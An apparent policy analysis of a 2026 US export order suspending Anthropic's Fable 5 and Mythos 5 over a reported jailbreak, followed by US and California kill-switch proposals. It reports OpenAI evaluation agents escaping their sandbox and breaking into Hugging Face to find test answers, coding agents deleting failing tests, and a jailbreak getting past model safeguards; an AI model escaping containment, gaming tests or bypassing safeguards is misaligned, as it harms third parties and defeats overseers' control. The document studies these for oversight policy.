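Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had shared its first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions in April, warning that it was too good at finding weaknesses in software to distribute more widely. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend software against attack.

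The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model, and it threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). No company could get permission for millions of unidentified foreign users in an evening, so the licence requirement worked as an immediate ban.

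| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter; Anthropic cuts off both models for everyone |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the controls on both models have ended |
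| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 18 days are counted from the letter to the end of the controls, and most users regained access a day later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 returned first on the company's own website and products and was due to return later on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations.

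### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. American export rules treat anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident as foreign, along with companies incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic said that it could not reliably check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for all users.

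A company can block a country fairly easily. OpenAI blocked internet addresses in Italy in 2023 well enough to satisfy the regulator. But an internet address shows only roughly where a computer is, and the Commerce letter concerned who was using it. Anthropic had to cut off a French student in Boston but not an American in Paris. A payment card or phone number would not have shown a user's nationality either. Anthropic could have asked users to state their nationality, much as ChatGPT's age gate in Italy asked people to enter their age, but a company facing possible criminal charges had little reason to trust the answers.

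Business customers made the problem harder. When a firm builds a product on Claude, Anthropic deals with the firm's account and may know nothing about the people using the account or the product. An American company can employ foreign programmers and sell to foreign clients. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

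Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few customers connected, such as government agencies that already check their employees' citizenship. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's effects visible to every American customer. But the letter arrived on a Friday evening and allowed no time to sort users, which is enough to explain the decision without a political motive.

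### Two accounts of the trigger

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Reddie writes that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave the fullest statement of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

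Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already known. Neither the statement nor the company's longer account of 30 June mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. If officials did make such a request, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order, and its complaint about being taken by surprise is weaker.

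The longer account also contains a detail missing from the first. In one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw, which is a step beyond finding it. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same:

| Task in the Amazon report | Other models that could do it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Find the same flaws | Many weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
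| Demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw | Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

If Kimi, a Chinese model, could do everything in the report, then taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did not keep that ability from a foreign attacker. But the comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to use, and an official might worry more about what else the technique could release from a model as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic answered that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which the company's safeguards block as a precaution, and revealed no ability unique to Mythos.

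Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches to control that would treat this evidence differently. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government asks whether a model lets an adversary do something it could not already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control, however many other models share it. Anthropic's comparison is a good defence under the first approach but almost irrelevant under the second. Hoefer points out that nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. This is a fair argument for controlling a whole class of models, but a poor one for controlling one company's model while similar ones stay on sale. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

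Hoefer mentions another explanation, from a report based on a single source, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it. At least one security researcher who saw the underlying work called it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak".

The government has not published evidence that would settle the matter. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global,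 2026). He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had done the technical assessment. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch and the later ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is better supported by the public evidence, but it rests largely on the company's own tests.

### Was anything exported?

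Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally changes those rules in public, but it can also privately notify one company, in an "is informed" letter, that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment.

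BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a wider restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. No interdepartmental review took place before the Anthropic letter was sent.

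Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after Bloomberg had published the letter, finds problems with applying one in particular, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which concerns exports that could serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter also covered Canadians and Danes, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to that section and, if not, why it thought it could skip the process.

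Commerce can use both provisions only if something was exported. Exporting a model ordinarily means sending or taking it out of the country, but Fable 5's weights stayed on the servers that ran it. Commerce therefore also relied on the deemed export rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule deals with knowledge that can leave in someone's head or on their laptop.

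If a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office, who is not a US permanent resident, copies Fable 5's weights to run a test, Anthropic has given the engineer the technology itself, which is probably a deemed export to Canada. When a Canadian tourist in Chicago asks Fable 5 for a week of dinner recipes, the tourist receives only text, not the model's weights, design or source code. The order covers the tourist lawfully only if sending those recipes "releases" the model.

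BIS's earlier statements suggest that it doesn't. When the agency revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. That was still its position in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

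Commerce could reply that giving someone access to a model leaks the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answer a release. Distillation also takes a great many requests, so it is a better reason to cap each customer's use of a model than to refuse to give the tourist recipes.

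Rozenshtein suggests a different legal argument the government could make. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as some cyberattack tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular outputs. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, a point the two sides disputed.

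The Harvard Law Review essay called the directive's backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework "facially plausible" but also thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. Together, the two analyses suggest that Commerce could probably require a licence before foreign employees handled the weights, and might be able to control certain outputs. Its authority over ordinary users, such as the tourist, is weak, yet the order shut both models down because it covered those users.

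Members of Congress had already said that the law did not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22, to give BIS power over foreigners' use of controlled items through a network. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The sponsors of the Senate version said more cautiously that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Legislators' 2026 statements about a 2018 law would not bind a court, but Commerce would still have had to explain why so many of them voted to create this power if it already existed.

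The alternatives were no stronger. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the list of controlled technology in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, which nobody ever enforced, but completed the rescission only in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The entry for weights was therefore still in the regulations in June, but it would not have helped against users who never receive weights. The Treasury's sanctions against Russia do cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a chatbot's answers.

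### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. The legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management tools for lawyers run on Anthropic's models. Its development team includes Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked the court to set the order aside, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

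Legion argued that the government had exceeded the 2018 act and interfered with its contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company cannot recover a competitive position lost during a suspension. That claim is hard to accept in full, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and every rival that used it lost it at the same time. Legion could fall behind only competitors that relied on other companies' models.

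Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on that question, so Commerce can use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on. A short shutdown is hard to challenge because it can end before a court reaches the merits.

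### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners, and listed those partners in an annex. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give them Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own could also use the model.

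The annex avoided the problem of nationality by having Commerce approve employers instead of asking about each employee's citizenship. This was an allowlist of the kind O'Brien and colleagues had proposed. It suits a model with a small number of institutional users, but it could not restore public access to a chatbot.

Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter did not elaborate. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, so it was also letting officials influence who received a new model.

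After the order, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new classifier, trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit reaches only harmless material. It had already made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it judged that the technique fell inside the margin. When the new classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

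Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, and an attacker can keep trying it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse afterward.

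The new classifier raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, but said it would try to reduce the number. The company described the blocked behaviour as low-risk, and by that account its customers got a slightly worse tool for very little extra safety. The trade-off looks much better if Commerce was right about the danger.

Anthropic published four commitments to the government along with the announcement:

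- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them run their own tests before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication.
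- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them Commerce asked for. The announcement does not make them legally binding. Even so, after the formal controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could receive Mythos 5.

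The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A common scale would have been useful on 12 June, when one side spoke of a cyber weapon and the other of minor bugs. But this scale is not neutral between the two sides, because its first criterion gives a low score to anything that a weaker model can already do. That is the incremental-risk approach, under which the Amazon finding would hardly have counted. A government that prefers to control capabilities regardless of whether weaker models have them may not accept the scale.

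### What customers lost

Nobody has published an estimate of the shutdown's total cost. Economists could not repeat the comparison they made for Italy's ChatGPT ban, because no country kept access to Fable 5. A study would have to compare heavy users of Claude with light ones, and three days of use provides very little data.

The damage was limited partly because Anthropic's other models kept running, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Few can also have rebuilt their systems around a model released on Tuesday and withdrawn on Friday. The company's phrase "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" refers to how many could use Fable 5, not how many depended on it. The same order would cost far more if it hit a model that businesses had used for a year.

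Some of the clearest losses were in security, which the order was meant to protect. The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models partway through evaluating them. Axios reported that the cyber capabilities of allies around the world had suffered. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, although those who already had the April version could presumably keep using it. The ban on foreign employees may also have delayed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's own staff until 26 June.

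Foreign customers also learned that they could lose an American model overnight because of a letter they were not allowed to see. Some will want a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, or weights they can run themselves. Nobody has measured this effect, and one short shutdown may not have changed many contracts.

### The rules since June

Commerce has since issued a major rule on remote access, but it concerns chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physically shipped or transferred, so BIS can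 restrict remote computing without claiming that remote use is an export. Its letter to Anthropic depended on that claim.

The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not access to models. The rule it announced also formally removed the entry for AI model weights, so the published rules now contain less about AI models than they did on the day Anthropic received its letter.

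The Remote Access Security Act could fill the gap, depending on which text Congress adopts. The House version covers a foreign person's access through a network to any item under American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. That might include a hosted model, if the model counts as such an item. The Senate version covers only cloud infrastructure services, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines them too narrowly, so it may not cover chatbots. After the House vote the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and in late June supporters were still urging Congress to pass it (FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Legislators have also proposed explicit powers to shut down AI systems, but none of these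 proposals is law.

For models, an executive order of 2 June 2026, issued before the shutdown, tells agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow that route. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

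Following the voluntary route may not protect a developer either. Anthropic had worked with several agencies on the approach behind the executive order, and it says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Commerce still sent its letter three days after the release.

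## Kill switch bills in the United States and the British refusal

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because no American statute expressly lets officials order a company to switch off an AI model. Legislators in Washington and California want to create that power. They disagree about whether the government or the company should control a shutdown, and about how serious an incident must be to justify one.

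### From a veto to an attack

In 2024, California's legislature passed an early kill switch bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a very large model, developers would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of both the training run and the finished model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

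In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that two models were involved, one of them unreleased. Semafor reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score them. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

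Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the June shutdown. But the text Lieu published is dated 13 July, so the drafters had probably finished before the disclosure. This may be why the bill fits both cases less well than its sponsors suggest.

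### Who would need a switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one;
- it offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
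- it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would weigh the burden on small businesses against the need to cover companies whose work could advance abilities such as cyberattack.

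A large software company could be covered even if it builds its product on someone else's model. The company could cut off its own customers, but it could not stop the model for anyone else.

CISA would require each covered company to maintain the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security considers a risk;
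- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. A shutdown might also have to end scheduled tasks and revoke the passwords that agents use, but CISA would have to settle this in its rules. Those rules are due within 90 days of enactment, while the agency's voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems are due within 180 days. Companies could therefore have to build the switch before they see the government's advice on how to build it.

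Lieu's office says the bill would also require companies to be able to throttle a system, or slow it down or limit its use. The text requires only that the Secretary consider this, as part of a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The name recalls the title of O'Brien and colleagues' plan. The framework would match the response to the severity and immediacy of the risk. A company might first limit the system's speed, users or computing power, then disable one capability, then suspend the whole system or shut it down. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model, as many of Anthropic's customers did for themselves in June.

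### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, and excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interferes with it;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
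- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system causes a "loss-of-control scenario" by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of a loss of control: a system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

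These thresholds are very uneven, since unintended conduct must kill ten people or cause enormous damage to qualify, while a loss of control need not harm anyone. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program that is failing a test, and the agent deletes the test. The agent has arguably pursued a goal its operator did not intend. The developer would have to report this to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could in principle order a response. Coding agents do this often enough that CISA could receive a flood of trivial reports.

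The definition also leaves out dangerous abilities that nobody has yet used to cause harm. In the Amazon tests that led to the June shutdown, Fable 5 did what the researchers asked and no reported harm followed. That was probably not a covered incident, so the Act would not have authorised the shutdown. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill's text mentions credible risk only when describing the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare.

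### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take, and no judge would have to approve it beforehand. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did.

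Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators, but it carries the same risk of theft as Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the weights and telemetry, tells operators and users, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| After that confirmation | Homeland Security checks compliance by audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review |
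| 48 hours after the order | The company's time to ask the Secretary to reconsider ends; asking does not pause the order |
| Five days after the request | The Secretary's time to decide ends; no answer counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | The company's time to go to the D.C. Circuit ends |

The table lists the time limits in the bill, but the bill omits some important ones. It sets no deadline for the court to rule, no expiry date for the order, and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it. A company that fixed the fault in a week could remain shut down until the Secretary lifted the order or the court ruled. By contrast, an urgent order from Italy's data protection authority lapses unless the authority's board ratifies it.

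Only the company can use this appeal procedure. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would receive notice of an order where practicable but could not contest it under the bill.

### Whether the fines would work

A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general requirements, for example by having no means of stopping its system. The maximum would be $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider how serious the violation was and whether the company acted in good faith.

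These sums are small beside a leading developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the maximum penalty for defying an order would be about 11% of the company's daily revenue. If the model brought in more than that share, the company would earn more by continuing to sell it, before costs, than it would pay in penalties.

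The comparison leaves out contempt of court, which is a stronger sanction. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that then defied a judge's order could be held in contempt. The bill would also let CISA send inspectors, which would make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it had complied.

But a clause near the end of the bill could undermine the penalties. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering the defect. This makes sense for a report that failed to send. Read literally, though, it also protects a company whose shutdown mechanism breaks when the Secretary orders a shutdown. The company could take a month to repair the mechanism without a penalty while the system kept running. Congress could solve this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

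### Would the Act have covered the July attack?

OpenAI could argue that the attack was not a covered incident because, as the company said, it "occurred during an internal evaluation". The bill's exclusion covers red-teaming and "other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left once it was inside Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

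Homeland Security could answer that the test covered only OpenAI's environment and that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. This is the better reading, because the exclusion would otherwise protect a company when a dangerous experiment escaped and harmed someone else. The European Commission makes a similar argument about the research exemption in the EU's AI Act, though the Act's wording supports it less. Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

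A loss of control requires an unintended goal, and OpenAI might also say that its agents were pursuing the goal it had given them, a good result in the evaluation, by means it had not authorised. The bill's examples weaken this argument. They include changing safety restrictions without permission, and agents that break out of isolation have done something very similar.

A covered entity must offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it in the previous year. If those conditions apply to each model separately, OpenAI would have no duties for a model it had not released.

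That reading would produce absurd results. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the Act would not apply to it until at least 2027, by which time the developer might have replaced it. It makes more sense that once a company qualifies through its existing products, the duties apply to all its systems that cost enough to develop. The text allows this because it defines covered technology by development cost and doesn't require a release. OpenAI would then have needed a switch for the unreleased model too. A laboratory that developed equally powerful models but sold nothing would still fall outside the Act.

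If the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, stopping inference would have stopped them even while they were active inside another company's systems. But Homeland Security would have had to know about the attack in time. The bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an emergency order to limit the damage.

In August, Lieu again cited such attacks as a reason for Congress to pass the bill this year. He told CNBC that closed-weight models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

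### Other bills in Congress

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, wants to require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Paul feared an open-ended mandate that could extend to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

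The day before, senators had told The Next Web that they did not expect any of the main AI bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the failed bill the latest of several attempts by Congress to pass AI legislation. Kennedy's bill is probably S. 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among the proposals to require kill switches, along with a bill by Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican.

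Two newer proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

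Blocking a model before its release does little harm to customers, because nobody depends on it yet. But blocking release would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was using one of the models only internally. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, so the SAFE AI Act seems better suited to that kind of incident.

### California tries again

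On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up California's oversight of AI (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). The order revived parts of the bill he had rejected (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*) and gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The state needs legislation to impose such mechanisms on private companies.

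Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the emergency services office. Under the recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards for all AI developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

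The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This condition reduces the risk that officials will stop a system the company already has under control. But it could delay a shutdown while officials establish whether the company has refused, and it may not cover a company that tries to stop its model and fails.

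California's plan improves on the federal bill in two ways. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days under current state law, so officials could learn of an attack while it was still under way. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down, but the federal bill does not expressly require a company to test its switch.

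The independent auditors in California's plan would need some protection from the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that they keep getting work. One recommendation is that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that he intends to move quickly once in office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

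| Proposal | Who could stop a system | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, by ordering the company | After a covered incident | Not passed; in a House committee in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | When the company decides | Blocked from a fast-track vote |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval | Not passed |
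| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | When a model is dangerous | Discussion draft |
| California's recommendations | The state, by ordering the company | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act | Legislation needed |

California is also trying to use existing law to hold OpenAI responsible for the attacks its agents carried out. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). If California wins, developers will have a strong financial reason to isolate their tests properly. But the state filed the suit about four months after the attack, so a case like this cannot replace an emergency power.

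### Britain puts international agreement first

Britain's government has declined to pass its own AI law before other countries agree on common principles. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

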